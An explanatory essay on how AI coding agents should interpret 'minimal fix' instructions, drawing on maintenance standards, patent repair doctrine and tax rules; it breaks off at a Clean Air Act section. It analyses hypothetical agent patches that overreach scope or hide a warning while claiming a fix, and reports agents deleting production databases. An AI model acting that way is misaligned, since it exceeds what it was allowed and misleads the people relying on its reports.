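# Corrective maintenance or transformation: setting the scope of AI agents told to make minimal fixes

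## What an instruction to make a minimal fix leaves open

Corrective maintenance removes a fault so that a system works as intended again. Transformation changes what a system is for, how it behaves where it had no fault, or what others can rely on it to do. Either can start from the same complaint and resolve it, so the person who asked for a repair may not notice at once that they got a transformation.

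The difference matters more now that people hand repairs to AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. It takes an instruction in ordinary words and carries it out over many steps without further help. A coding agent works on software by reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results, and it continues until it judges the task finished. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four such products, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, which work on a developer's own machine with access to its command line, files and network. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer that from context.

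The instruction "Fix this, and change as little as possible" identifies a fault but doesn't describe the repaired state or specify what kind of change to minimize. The agent therefore has to work out most of its task scope, which is the set of changes that an instruction authorizes, whether stated or implied. In the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details on its own while controlling side effects. This advice is reasonable, but it assumes that the agent can tell a missing detail from a side effect.

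### Kinds of maintenance

Swanson (1976), in *The Dimensions of Maintenance*, divided software maintenance into three kinds according to the reason for the change, and the names are still used. As Purushothaman and Perry restate them in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, corrective maintenance deals with defects that come to light once the software is in use, adaptive maintenance fits the software to changes in its surroundings, and perfective maintenance removes inefficiencies, improves performance or makes the code easier to maintain.

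The current international standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2022). Its final draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2021), has five kinds:

- **Corrective** maintenance corrects problems that someone has discovered after delivery, so that the product satisfies its defined requirements.
- **Preventive** maintenance corrects latent faults before they occur in live use.
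- **Adaptive** maintenance keeps the product usable when its environment changes, for example after an upgrade of the operating system.
- **Additive** maintenance adds functions or features.
- **Perfective** maintenance improves performance, maintainability and other qualities, or the information that users get.

The draft classifies adaptive, additive and perfective work as enhancement, meaning a change that implements a new requirement, and states that "an enhancement is not a software correction". This distinction is close to the one between corrective maintenance and transformation. It is not perfectly clean even in the draft, because under one of its notes, adaptive work can start from a request for correction when the environment has already changed.

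None of the five definitions specifies a number of lines. Size comes up only at the upper limit of additive maintenance, where ISO/IEC/IEEE note that larger changes "can involve a new development effort". Otherwise the standard classifies work by its purpose, so a one-line change can belong to any of the five kinds.

Records from real projects support this. Purushothaman and Perry studied about a decade of changes to one part of a telephone switch's software, nearly two million lines of code. Nearly 10 percent of the changes touched a single line, and these were divided among repair, new development and improvement in roughly the same pattern as changes overall. Mockus and Votta (2000), in *Identifying Reasons for Software Changes using Historic Databases*, sorted some 33,000 changes by the words in their descriptions, with "fix" or "bug" marking a correction. Corrections tended to be small.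 They made up 34 to 46 percent of the changes, depending on how unclear cases are counted, but only 18 to 27 percent of the added and deleted lines. Mockus and Votta suggest that size, together with the time a change took, could help identify its purpose. That may work across thousands of changes, but it is weak evidence about a single patch. A small correction also need not be easy. Developers rated 12 of 51 corrective changes as hard, compared with 1 of 54 perfective ones.

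Sorting by purpose, which Tripathy and Naik (2015) call "intention-based" in *Software Evolution and Maintenance*, has its own weakness. Anyone who writes a patch in response to a bug report intends a correction, so the patch is labelled "corrective" whatever it does. Khan, Chapin and colleagues, in *Types of software evolution and software maintenance*, therefore proposed classifying maintenance by observable evidence. As Tripathy and Naik present the scheme, an observer compares the software before and after the work and answers a series of yes-or-no questions. The observer asks whether the source code changed and whether the functions that customers experience changed. If those functions changed, the observer asks whether the work removed some of them ("reductive"), fixed bugs in them ("corrective"), or replaced or extended them ("enhancive").

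### An invented example with five patches

The following case is invented, and the same five patches will serve for every test in later sections. A firm uses a small program to turn orders into invoices. The program goes through the lines of an order with a loop that stops one step too early:

`for i in range(len(lines) - 1)`

The last line of every invoice is therefore missing. A customer who ordered goods for 40, 25 and 10 euros gets an invoice for 65 instead of 75, and an order with only one line produces an empty invoice. A separate check compares the invoice with the order and shows the clerk a warning that the totals do not match. The clerk tells an agent to fix the missing line and to change as little as possible. Five patches could come back:

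- **Patch A** corrects the loop bound by removing the "- 1". The last line returns.
- **Patch B** makes the same correction and also rejects negative amounts. The firm enters refunds as negative amounts, so refunds no longer go through.
- **Patch C** rewrites the function with another library. The invoices are correct, and identical to those that patch A gives.
- **Patch D** replaces the program with one that issues correct invoices in a new format.
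- **Patch E** hides the warning about wrong totals. The last line stays missing.

Classified by purpose, all five patches are corrective maintenance, because they answer the same complaint. The before-and-after questions distinguish them better. Patch E removes something the clerk had and repairs nothing, so it is reductive. Patch D is enhancive because it replaces a function that customers experience.

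Patch B is harder to classify because it both fixes a bug and removes a function, so the answer to both questions is yes. The scheme gives each piece of work only the type with the greater impact, and it ranks corrective above reductive, so Patch B is labelled corrective. Tripathy and Naik also list "adding defensive programming strategies" among ordinary corrective work, and a check against negative amounts is a fair example. The questions are therefore useful here mainly during classification, since the final label doesn't record that the patch removed refunds.

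ISO/IEC/IEEE define emergency maintenance as an unscheduled change that keeps a system running temporarily, "pending corrective maintenance", and they allow it to limit functions or outputs. Patch E as described is not such a stopgap, because it keeps nothing running that would otherwise have stopped, and the agent presents it as the finished fix. It might have qualified if the warning had blocked all invoicing on the last day of the month and the agent had switched the warning off with a note that the real repair was still to come.

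### Four meanings of "minimal"

The clerk's "as little as possible" could refer to the program's text, its behavior, the people around it, or the limits of the request. How the patches compare depends on which of these the clerk meant. The line counts are part of the invented example.

| Patch | Lines changed | Behavior changed, apart from the missing line | Others affected | Within the task scope? |
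|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | None | Nobody | Yes |
| B | 4 | Negative amounts rejected | Staff and customers who need refunds | No |
| C | About 40 | None | Colleagues who maintain the code | Open to dispute |
| D | All | Every invoice has a new format | Customers and their bookkeeping software | No |
| E | 1 | Warning gone, fault still there | Staff who relied on the warning | No |

A minimal fix can mean one that changes **few lines**. This is the easiest meaning to measure and probably the one a programmer thinks of first. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) call it over-editing when a repair works but changes more code than the fix requires. In one of their cases, which closely resembles the invoicing fault, changing one line fixes a loop-boundary error, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both versions passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues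 prefer short patches because they are quick to review, preserve undocumented design choices, and are less likely to break something the tests do not cover.

The older telephone-switch data support the last point. Purushothaman and Perry found that fewer than 4 percent of one-line changes introduced an error, while the rate for changes of more than 500 lines was close to 50 percent. But a line count doesn't distinguish patch A from patch E, or show how much depends on the changed line. Purushothaman and Perry also cite the programmer Gerald Weinberg's account of a one-character change that cost a company 1.6 billion dollars.

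"Minimal" can mean that the fix changes little behavior. On this reading, the agent may rewrite as much code as it likes as long as the program does the same things as before, apart from the fault. Patch C is then as good as patch A, and patch B is much worse than C, although it is only three lines longer than A. But how much a patch changes depends on the baseline, which somebody has to choose. Compared with the faulty program, patch A changes every invoice the firm sends, patch E changes none of them, and an empty patch scores best. Compared with the program as the firm believed it to work, patch A changes nothing.

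**Little effect on others.** A fix that barely changes a program's behavior usually has little effect on other people, but there are exceptions. Patch C leaves the behavior alone, yet a colleague has to review 40 new lines, and the firm now depends on a library that someone must keep up to date. If an agent moved the invoice number from the left of the page to the right, the program's behavior would hardly change, but a customer whose software reads the number from its old position would have to rewrite that software. An agent that sees only the code often cannot know who would be affected in this way.

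A minimal fix can also mean **nothing beyond what the instruction authorized**. The other three meanings compare two states of the world, while this one compares an action with a request, so the same patch can pass or fail depending on what the clerk said. If the clerk had mentioned that the firm had already decided to move to the other library, the same patch C would be within the task scope. Qu and colleagues define the authorized actions as those that a prompt allows "explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" matters most here, because nobody told the agent to leave refunds alone, and any clerk would have assumed that this didn't need saying.

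Patch C is the one reasonable people will disagree about. It does what a clerk who never looks at code wanted if they meant "don't disturb my invoices", but not what a programmer wanted if they meant "give me something I can check in a minute".

### Overreach and under-repair

A change outside the task scope is overreach, even if it is harmless or an improvement. Patches B and D are clear cases, and so is C if the programmer gave the instruction. A small change that does not restore the lost function is under-repair. Patch E is both, because it fails to restore the line and its single edit removes a working warning that nobody had asked the agent to touch.

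An agent told to "change as little as possible" should therefore, on a sensible reading, first keep only the patches that restore what was lost, then choose the one that changes least. The instruction cannot mean "make the smallest change", because the smallest change is none. The first step rules out patch E, whatever its size. In practice, that step depends on an oracle, a check such as a set of tests that accepts or rejects a state of the program. If the only check is whether the warning still appears, patch E passes. The second step can also allow a large patch. If earlier programmers had copied the faulty loop into 30 places that all print invoices, a complete repair might touch 30 lines, and an agent that corrected only one to keep the patch small would have under-repaired.

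Overreach can do damage out of all proportion to the task. Qu and colleagues mention an agent from the company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased a firm's production database and a backup during a migration in 2026. Most overreach is far milder. Somebody reads 40 lines instead of one, or a clerk spends a morning finding out why a refund bounced. Even harmless extra changes take up a reviewer's time, because the reviewer has to read them to know they are harmless.

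Under-repair leaves the original fault in place for longer, and figures for how often it happens are hard to find. Purushothaman and Perry estimated that roughly 40 percent of bug fixes introduced further bugs. They assumed that a fix was wrong if a later fix changed the same lines, but some of those later fixes may have dealt with an older fault that the first one left behind. Purushothaman and Perry set this possibility aside after looking at some sample data, but the 40 percent is still better read as a sign that repairs often need a second attempt than as a rate of new errors.

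Patch E is worse than an ordinary failed repair. The faulty program at least showed the clerk a warning on every invoice, so the clerk knew something was wrong. After patch E, the firm keeps billing 65 euros for goods worth 75, and it may not find out until someone compares the year's invoices with the orders.

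## How patent law separates repair from making a new article

Patch C rewrites the firm's invoicing function so that it does what the old one should have done. The invoices can't show whether the result is the old program repaired or a new one in its place. Courts have faced similar questions about machines since at least 1850. They have to answer them because, under patent law, a repairer owes nothing, while someone who makes a new article without permission may owe damages.

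A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for a limited time. Once the owner sells an article that embodies the invention, the owner's control over that article ends, which lawyers call exhaustion. The buyer can use, mend, alter, resell or discard the article, but has not bought the right to make another. In *Jazz Photo Corporation v. International Trade Commission* (2001), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, said that ownership doesn't extend to constructing "an essentially new article on the template of the original". American courts call this reconstruction, and someone who keeps replacing the parts of an old machine may eventually have done it.

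### Planing-machine knives and cotton ties

The leading early case is *Wilson v. Simpson et al*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1850. It concerned the Woodworth planing machine, which combined cutting knives with a roller that pressed on the plank. When the patent's first term ended and an extension began, people who already had machines kept the right to use them but had no right to make new ones. A well-made machine lasted several years, but its knives wore out every 60 to 90 days, and the defendants kept replacing them.

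The plaintiff's lawyers pointed out that Woodworth had invented the combination of frame, roller and knives, not the parts themselves, which anyone could make. They argued that the combination was gone once the knives wore out, so whoever restored it was making the patented machine. They did not claim that taking a knife out briefly destroys the machine, since the person who removes it means to put it back.

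The US Supreme Court reasoned that a machine with a worn-out part still exists, though it doesn't work, and that its action is "only suspended". If the damage is partial, "repair is restoration, and not reconstruction", even when the replaced part is essential. The Court asked whether the better claim belonged to a patent owner who wanted the whole machine to stand idle because one part had failed, or to a buyer who had paid to use the whole machine. It also asked how putting new knives into a machine already sold harmed the patent owner.

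The court also considered what the inventor planned. Other parts wear out too, but the knives were special because the inventor designed the machine to run only with a succession of them. Everyone expected the frame and the other lasting parts to serve for as long as their materials held together. A buyer could repair those parts but could not expect to use the machine for longer than they lasted.

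Both lines of reasoning give the same answer for the knives, but they can give different answers for a part that lasts a while yet still wears out before the rest. A century later, judges disagreed about which was the real rule.

The Court also described a limit. If a patent covers a single shaped piece of wood, metal or glass and that piece breaks beyond mending, its owner has to buy another, because making a new one would be "entire reconstruction". But if the same piece is one element of a larger patented machine, the machine's owner may replace it. Whether a replacement is a repair therefore depends on what counts as the whole article. Patent lawyers can look this up in the patent's numbered claims, which list the elements of the invention, but an instruction to an agent rarely comes with such a list.

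In *Cotton-Tie Company v. Simmons* (1882), the US Supreme Court held that rebuilding patented cotton-bale ties from scrap was not repair and infringed the patents. Each tie was an iron band with a buckle that held its two ends. Cotton mills cut the bands when the bales arrived, and band and buckle became scrap worth a cent and a quarter a pound. The defendants bought the scrap, straightened and rolled the pieces of band, riveted them together, cut them to length and sold them with the old buckles as ties. The patent owner sold new ties at six cents a pound.

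The US Circuit Court for the District of Rhode Island dismissed the suit in *American Cotton-Tie Co. v. Simmons*, but the US Supreme Court reversed. The Court reasoned that the mill had cut the band because the tie was no longer needed to hold the bale together in transit, and had thereby "voluntarily destroyed" the tie's capacity for use. That left nothing to repair, so the defendants had made new ties, even though they had not changed the buckles.

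### A single test or a list of factors

The US Supreme Court case *Aro Manufacturing Co. v. Convertible Top Replacement Co.* (1961) concerned a patent on a folding top for convertible cars. The top combined a flexible fabric, a supporting structure, and a mechanism that seals the fabric against the body of the car to keep out rain. The fabric lasted about three years, while the other parts normally lasted as long as the car, and Aro sold replacement fabric cut to fit. A company that only supplies such a part is liable only if the customer who fits it infringes, so the Court had to decide whether a car owner who puts new fabric on an old frame makes a new top.

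Two lower courts had found that replacing the fabric was reconstruction. The Court of Appeals thought the fabric lasted too long and cost too much for an owner to rationally regard replacing it as a minor repair. The company that held the patent rights proposed a fuller rule, under which replacing a part is reconstruction if the part is relatively durable, expensive and hard to replace, and is essential to the invention.

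Justice Whittaker, writing for the US Supreme Court, rejected both versions. Reconstruction requires that the article as a whole has become spent and that someone has then carried out "a second creation of the patented entity". Replacing unpatented parts one at a time is repair, whether the owner replaces the same part repeatedly or different parts in turn, and however essential the part is or however costly or difficult it is to replace. Whittaker reasoned that a patent on a combination covers only the combination. The patent's claims did not cover the fabric on its own, so stopping others from selling it would have created a monopoly over something nobody had patented.

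Four of the nine justices did not accept this test. Justice Brennan agreed that the new fabric was a repair, but thought that replacing even one unpatented part could sometimes be reconstruction. Brennan wanted courts to weigh several factors, none of them decisive alone:

- how long the replaced part lasts compared with the whole
- how important the part is to the inventive idea
- what the part costs compared with the whole
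- what the patent owner and the buyer understood and intended about parts that perish
- whether the new part replaces a worn-out one or serves some other purpose

Brennan's list of factors was not exhaustive. In a footnote he added, for example, whether the new parts make up most of the structure. For the car top, the factors mostly favored repair. The other parts lasted several times as long as the fabric and cost about $400, while a new fabric cost between $30 and $70. The shape of the fabric mattered to the invention, but so did a wiping arm that pressed the fabric against the car and made the top weathertight.

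Justice Black joined the majority and wrote separately to attack such lists. The case itself was the best evidence for his objection, since three Court of Appeals judges had considered factors of this kind and found reconstruction, while Brennan considered the same fabric and found repair. If judges with the full record could not agree, a small manufacturer had little chance of knowing in advance whether it could sell cut cloth, and a wrong guess could mean paying triple damages.

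Black also objected to individual factors. He argued that comparing how long parts last if left alone made little sense, because owners may patch each part to make it last. He said that asking what the buyer and seller had in mind would amount to "psychoanalysis".

Black's own test was simply whether somebody had made the article, but applying it also takes judgment. Black admitted that the Court might have to refine it for someone who builds a whole patented machine except for a single bolt, or a garment except for a button. If leaving out one bolt doesn't excuse the builder, a court has to decide how many missing parts would.

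Justice Harlan, who dissented with two colleagues, relied on the Court's five earlier decisions. Harlan noted that each dispute was about one element of a combination, yet two had ended in a finding of reconstruction and three in a finding of repair. So the fact that Aro replaced only one part could not settle the matter. One of the two reconstruction cases was the cotton-tie case. In the other, a competitor supplied phonograph records for a patented talking machine, although the customers' old records had neither worn out nor broken. Harlan agreed with Brennan that several factors counted, but the lower courts had already considered them, so Harlan would have let their finding of reconstruction stand.

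The majority's rule depends heavily on the meaning of "spent", which makes it less simple than it looks. An article can be spent while some of its parts are sound, as the cotton ties were when their buckles were still good. But an article isn't necessarily spent because it has stopped working, as a planing machine does when its knives wear out. The difference seems to be that the machine was designed to take new knives, whereas the tie had done the only job it was meant to do. That is a judgment about design and expectation, close to the fourth factor on Brennan's list.

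Brennan also quoted a remark from an older case, *Hess-Bright*, that judges can say with more or less confidence whether a particular piece of work was repair or a making over, but "neither the one nor the other can be defined". This helps explain why the argument never ended. The remark plausibly describes what judges do, but it is less useful to a supplier, who has to decide before doing the work, which was Black's complaint.

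### Disposable cameras and new molds

The camera case, *Jazz Photo*, involved more work than fitting a new car top. Fuji sold cameras that were preloaded with film and intended for a single use. The photo processor broke open a weakened part of the plastic case to remove the film. Firms abroad refilled the discarded cameras, and importers brought them into the United States. The International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can bar imports, decided that 26 companies had infringed Fuji's patents.

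The refurbishers admitted to eight steps: removing the cardboard cover, cutting open the case, inserting new film and a container to receive it, replacing the winding wheel in certain models, replacing the battery in flash cameras, resetting the counter, resealing the case and adding a new cardboard cover. The Commission called this reconstruction. Customers had discarded the cameras after their one use, so in its view the refurbishers were making new single-use cameras rather than helping the old ones last their intended life.

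The Federal Circuit accepted that the Commission had reasons for this view but held that precedent required the opposite result. It looked at how much useful capacity the camera still had and at the role of the new parts in restoring it. The changes all had to do with replacing the film, and the rest of the camera stayed as Fuji had sold it. The court compared the cameras with earlier cases, some of which involved far heavier work:

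| Article | Work done | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Navy gun mounts | Large-scale overhaul, with parts exchanged between mounts and some new parts | Repair |
| Truck clutches | Discarded clutches taken apart, cleaned and reassembled, with worn parts replaced | Repair |
| Water filter | Whole cartridge with the spent filter replaced | Repair |
| Cooking device | Non-stick coating applied again | Repair |
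| Drill | New cutting tip built once the old one could no longer be sharpened | Reconstruction |

The amount of work does not explain these results, since replacing a drill tip is a smaller job than overhauling a gun mount. The camera result is also hard to reconcile with the cotton-tie result, because in both cases somebody deliberately broke the article once it had served its one purpose. The cameras differ mainly in how much survived. A refurbisher could reseal the case around a working shutter and lens, while the cotton-tie defendants had to piece together a new band. That is a difference of degree, and the Federal Circuit described repair and reconstruction as lying on "a continuum".

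Fuji had made clear that it did not intend reuse. It stated in one of its patents that opening the package made reuse impossible, and it printed instructions on the packaging not to remove the film. The court held that a patent owner's intention does not turn repair into reconstruction unless an enforceable contract supports it, and that printed instructions and warnings are not such a contract.

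The cotton ties had raised a similar question, because every buckle was stamped "Licensed to use once only". In *Aro*, Whittaker wrote that the Court had considered this stamp important, and Harlan replied that it had not affected the decision. Harlan seems to be right, because the 1882 opinion mentions the stamp among the facts but not in its explanation of why the defendants had reconstructed the tie.

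The ruling on the cameras protected only refurbishers who could show what they had done. Once Fuji had shown that its patents covered the refurbished cameras, companies claiming repair had to prove it. Some had refused to disclose their methods, and others had given evidence that the judge didn't believe. The orders against them stayed in force because the court would not excuse "unknown processes". Fuji also sued Jazz for damages, and the court awarded Fuji $29.8 million after a jury trial, according to a later opinion by the US International Trade Commission.

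The Federal Circuit's *Husky Injection Molding Systems v. R & D Tool & Engineering Co* (2002) dealt with parts that were not worn out at all. Husky sold machines that mold hollow plastic pieces, which another process later blows up into containers. The patented machine included a carrier plate in which the pieces cool. A customer who wanted a different shape of container needed a new mold and a matching plate, and customers typically changed the design after three to five years. R & D Tool sold such sets for Husky's machines. The court sorted the earlier decisions into three situations:

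- **The whole article is spent**, and somebody rebuilds it so that it works again, as with the cotton ties. This is reconstruction.
- **One part is spent**, and somebody replaces it, as with the planing-machine knives and the car top. This is repair, even if the owner eventually replaces every worn-out part in turn.
- **A part still works**, but somebody replaces it so that the machine can do something different. The Supreme Court had called this "kin to repair" when the new owners of some fish-canning machines converted them from one-pound to five-ounce cans.

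R & D Tool's molds and plates belonged to the last group, and the court ruled in the company's favor. In the invoicing program, such a change would be transformation, because it would alter behavior that wasn't faulty. Patent law allows this kind of change to a machine because the patent owner's only remaining right is to stop people from making further copies, and a converted canning machine is still the copy that the owner sold.

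The court recognized that a repairer could take this too far. Putting new spark plugs in a patented car is repair, but few people would call it repair to keep the spark plugs and replace the rest of the car all at once. The court therefore thought that "some concept of proportionality" might be part of the distinction, but it did not say how much replacement would be too much. It did decide that replacing a readily replaceable part does not infringe, whether or not the part has worn out and however essential it is to the invention.

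This test explains the outcome in the earlier drill case, *Sandvik*. The drill's maker had not designed the tip to be replaceable, nobody expected it to wear out long before the shank, and it was hard to remove. Fitting a new tip took several steps of shaping and joining. The court considered the nature of the repairer's work, the design of the device and how long its parts last, whether a market had developed for making or servicing the part, and objective evidence of what the patent owner intended.

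In *Husky*, the Federal Circuit repeated Brennan's factors with approval, but it also called *Aro* a "bright-line test" and noted that the *Aro* majority had rejected them. The court reconciled the factors with *Aro* by reading *Aro* as a rule about replaceable parts, which leaves courts free to ask first whether a part is replaceable. That reading may be fair, since the car top in *Aro* clearly was replaceable. But it means that American courts still need a list of factors for the harder cases, and that they use it to decide whether a part is replaceable, one step earlier than Brennan proposed.

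The simple rule also did not give suppliers all the certainty that Black had hoped for. In another suit brought by Husky, a magistrate judge in Ohio had considered the same issue and found reconstruction. A Missouri court then declined to follow that decision and ruled for R & D Tool.

### British and German courts

Under the British Patents Act 1977, a person who "makes" a patented product without consent infringes the patent. In *Schütz (UK) Limited v Werit (UK) Limited* (2013), the UK Supreme Court discussed at length *United Wire*, a 2000 decision on the word "makes" by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

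*United Wire* concerned sifting screens, each with two wire meshes glued to a metal frame at different tensions. The meshes tore quickly, but the frames were durable. The defendants collected used frames, sandblasted them to bare metal, applied fresh adhesive and bonded new meshes to them. The trial judge was "narrowly persuaded" that this was repair. The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords held that the defendants had made new screens. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the old screen ceased to exist once the meshes were off and the frame was bare, leaving only "a skeleton or chassis" for a new one. Lord Bingham thought it better to ask only whether the defendants had made the patented article, and not whether they had repaired it.

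A torn mesh on a durable frame looks much like worn fabric on a durable car top, yet the courts reached opposite results. *Aro* might allow the mesh to be replaced, because the frame had not worn out. The British judges gave more weight to how far the defendants had taken the old screen apart before rebuilding it.

Each container in *Schütz* holds around 1,000 litres of liquid in a plastic bottle, which sits inside a metal cage on a pallet. The patent covered the whole container, but the new idea in it was a flexible weld joint that made the cage stronger and more durable. Used bottles are often damaged or contain toxic residues, and a cage can be expected to need five or six replacement bottles on average during its life. A company called Delta took used Schütz containers, repaired the cages if necessary and put in bottles from another manufacturer, Werit.

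The trial judge asked whether the part that was kept, the cage, contained the whole inventive idea. The judge held that it did, so Delta had not made a new container. The Court of Appeal followed *United Wire* and held that the container ceased to exist when its bottle was removed, so fitting another bottle made a new container. The UK Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge's result but not with either court's method. The Act protects the product as the patent claims it, and this claim included the bottle, so the trial judge's question, though attractively simple, was too narrow. The Court of Appeal's reasoning went too far the other way, because it would treat replacing almost any part as making a new article.

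Lord Neuberger showed this with two imagined repairs. If only the detachable lid of a bottle broke, nobody could plausibly say that a new lid made a new container, even though the container would be unusable without one. If the cage was ruined and the bottle was still good, putting the old bottle into a new cage would be making. The actual case lay somewhere between the two, and the court decided it by weighing five factors:

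- The bottle was a free-standing part that could be replaced.
- It had no connection with the inventive idea.
- It had a much shorter life than the cage.
- It could not be described as the main component.
- Apart from replacing it, Delta did only routine repairs.

*United Wire* differed on most of these points. The mesh did not exist separately from the frame, the defendants had to demolish part of the screen to remove it, the invention lay in the mesh or was closely connected with it, and anyone would have called the work manufacture. Even so, the court admitted that the question about the bottle was "by no means clear", because the bottle was essential, was one of only two or three components, and seemed to have a larger surface than the cage.

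Two of these factors, the life of the part and its connection with the inventive idea, are also on Brennan's list. The majority in *Aro* had refused to consider the second. Lord Neuberger shared Black's concern to some extent, because his judgment lists clarity and certainty among the things a court should bear in mind. But Schütz sued in August 2008, and Delta's supplier had to wait until March 2013 to learn that the bottles did not infringe. In that time the supplier won, lost and won again on the same facts.

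Germany's highest court for patent cases, the Bundesgerichtshof, had ruled on the German version of the same patent in July 2012. The UK Supreme Court describes the German court's approach as a balancing of interests. The two main considerations are whether people would normally expect to replace the part during the product's life, and whether the technical effects of the invention appear in the replaced part. If a part embodies essential elements of the inventive idea, replacing it may count as making a new article even though the part wears out regularly. For the containers, the second consideration favored the reconditioners, because the improved welds had no effect in the bottle.

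The first consideration is largely about the market. According to *The German Federal Supreme Court defines the exchange of parts versus new-manufacture*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Grünecker, the decisive point is whether the trade sees the exchange as usual maintenance that does not change the product's identity as a marketable good. The Bundesgerichtshof suggested that fitting a new bottle would count as making a new container if buyers thought the used container was practically worthless without one. It lacked the evidence to decide this, so it sent the case back for a finding on how many used containers their owners gave away.

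The UK Supreme Court agreed that the price of the used article could be relevant, but wanted courts to treat it with caution. An owner may gladly give a container away to avoid paying to dispose of it. The value of an old cage also depends on the price of metal, and the same work should not change from repair to making because that price fell. These are good reasons not to rely on price alone, but they don't affect the other part of the German inquiry, which concerns what people in the trade expect to replace.

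Sometimes customers have no opinion about the patented item itself, because it reaches them only inside a larger product. The Bundesgerichtshof (2017) considered such a case, involving a patent on a drum unit inside a printer cartridge. The judges held that only the technical effect then counts, so the question is whether the replaced parts are the ones that produce that effect. In a companion case decided the same day, the Bundesgerichtshof (2017) dismissed a suit against sellers of reconditioned toner cartridges.

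The UK Supreme Court and the German Bundesgerichtshof agreed that a party's own name for its work does not decide whether the work is repair. The English Court of Appeal had counted it against Delta that the company described its containers as "re-manufactured". The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, and the UK Supreme Court sided with it, holding that the issue was not "how a party views or markets its products". American judges have also been wary of names. They treated the truck clutches as repaired although the trade called the work rebuilding, and in the camera case the Federal Circuit chose the word "refurbish" because it implied neither repair nor the making of a new article. On this approach, listing patch D as a bug fix in a change log would not be evidence that it is one.

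## How tax, safety and environmental rules separate maintenance from modification

In the patent cases, the numbered claims defined the whole article, but no statute specified which part of it to measure the work against, which earlier condition to compare the result with, or how much replacement was too much. Judges had to work out most of this themselves. Repairers also had no general duty to keep records, and some of the camera refurbishers lost because they could not show what they had done.

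Regulators who draw a similar line between maintenance and modification must apply it to thousands of businesses, most of which will never go to court, so they have put more of it in writing. Four such sets of rules cover business property, sources of air pollution, medical devices and AI systems.

| Rules | What they compare | With what | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax rules | The property after the work | Its condition before the wear or damage | The taxpayer |
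| US Clean Air Act | A plant's emissions after a change | Its emissions in an earlier period | The plant's operator |
| US medical device rules | The device's performance, safety and intended use | The original manufacturer's specifications | The firm that does the work |
| EU AI Act | The AI system's compliance and purpose | The system as its provider first assessed it | The provider, or whoever modifies the system |

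In each case, the person who first classifies the work has an interest in calling it maintenance, which usually costs less or brings fewer duties than modification. Officials and courts may review that decision, sometimes years later. An agent that labels its own patch a bug fix is in a similar position.

### Repairs and improvements in US tax law

A US business that repairs its equipment can generally deduct the cost from that year's income. If it improves the equipment, it must capitalize the cost, which usually means deducting it over several years. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amounts paid to improve tangible property* (2020), and their main tests go back to the Internal Revenue Service's *Guidance Regarding Deduction and Capitalization of Expenditures Related to Tangible Property* (2013). The rules apply to physical property, so they would not cover the invoicing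 program, but the order in which a taxpayer works through them would suit most repairs.

The taxpayer first identifies the unit of property. For most property other than buildings, a unit includes all the components that the owner can only put into service together. A locomotive is one unit, including its engine, generators and batteries. A law firm's laptop and printer are separate units because the firm can use either without the other. For a building, the taxpayer applies the tests separately to the structure and to each main system, such as the plumbing or the elevators. An owner who replaces all the pipes in an office tower therefore has to compare the work with the plumbing system rather than the whole building.

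The taxpayer then asks whether the work did any of three things to that unit:

- **Betterment** includes correcting a material defect that the property had before the taxpayer acquired it, or that arose during its production. It also includes material additions and work that should materially increase the property's capacity, efficiency, strength or quality.
- **Restoration** includes replacing a major component, and bringing property back into use after it has fallen into such disrepair that it no longer works.
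- **Adaptation** fits the property to a new or different use. A manufacturer that turns its factory into a showroom has adapted the building.

In these tax rules, "restoration" means almost the opposite of what it meant in the planing-machine case, where the US Supreme Court equated it with repair. A farmer who lets an outbuilding decay until it is unusable and then makes it usable again must capitalize the cost, even though the work only returns the building to its old function. That makes sense for a tax designed to match costs with the years that benefit from them. It would be a poor rule for an agent, because a program that has stopped working altogether is the kind that most needs repair.

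When work repairs damage, the taxpayer compares the property after the work with its condition just before the damage. In one of the regulation's examples, a small shop loses many of its wooden roof shingles in a storm, and the owner replaces all the shingles. If the new shingles are also wooden, the work is not a betterment, even though the roof is far better than it was the day after the storm. If wooden shingles are no longer on the market and the owner uses comparable asphalt ones, the work is still not a betterment, even though asphalt is stronger. But if the owner chooses a composite material that needs no maintenance, resists fire and carries a 50-year warranty, the new roof is a betterment. By the same reasoning, patch C's new library would be easier to defend if the old one were no longer available than if the agent just preferred the new one.

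This comparison works because the roof was sound before the storm. Defects that were there from the start are treated differently. In another example, a business buys land without knowing that fuel tanks left by earlier occupants have leaked into the soil. The cleanup is a betterment because the land was contaminated before the purchase. The loop in the invoicing program may also have been wrong since it was written, in which case even patch A could be a betterment under this rule, if the fault was material.

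Software doesn't wear out as a roof does, and many of its faults have been there from the start. Comparing a program only with its own past would therefore class a lot of ordinary bug fixing as improvement. When the clerk asks for a fix, it makes sense to compare the program with what it was supposed to do, even if it never did it.

The amount of work matters most for restoration, but the regulation sets no fixed percentage. If an office building has 300 exterior windows that make up 25 percent of its surface, replacing 100 of them is not a restoration, but replacing 200 is. If the windows make up 90 percent of the surface, replacing 100 is a restoration. The taxpayer has to consider both how many parts the work replaced and how much of the whole they form.

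A safe harbor for routine maintenance also settles the matter in the taxpayer's favor. It covers recurring work that keeps property in its ordinary operating condition, if the owner reasonably expected, when first putting the property into service, to do the work more than once within a set period. That period is ten years for a building. For other property, it is the class life, an official figure for how long that type of property lasts. Aircraft have a class life of 12 years, so an airline that expects to overhaul its engines about every four years can use the safe harbor, even if the overhaul involves taking the whole engine apart. As with the planing-machine knives, the expectation at the start matters more than the size of the job, but the safe harbor does not cover betterments or adaptations, however regular they are.

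### Routine maintenance under the Clean Air Act

Under the US Clean Air Act, a company that builds a large power plant or factory has to get a permit through New Source Review and usually has to install modern pollution controls. An older plant can often run without these controls until its operator modifies it.

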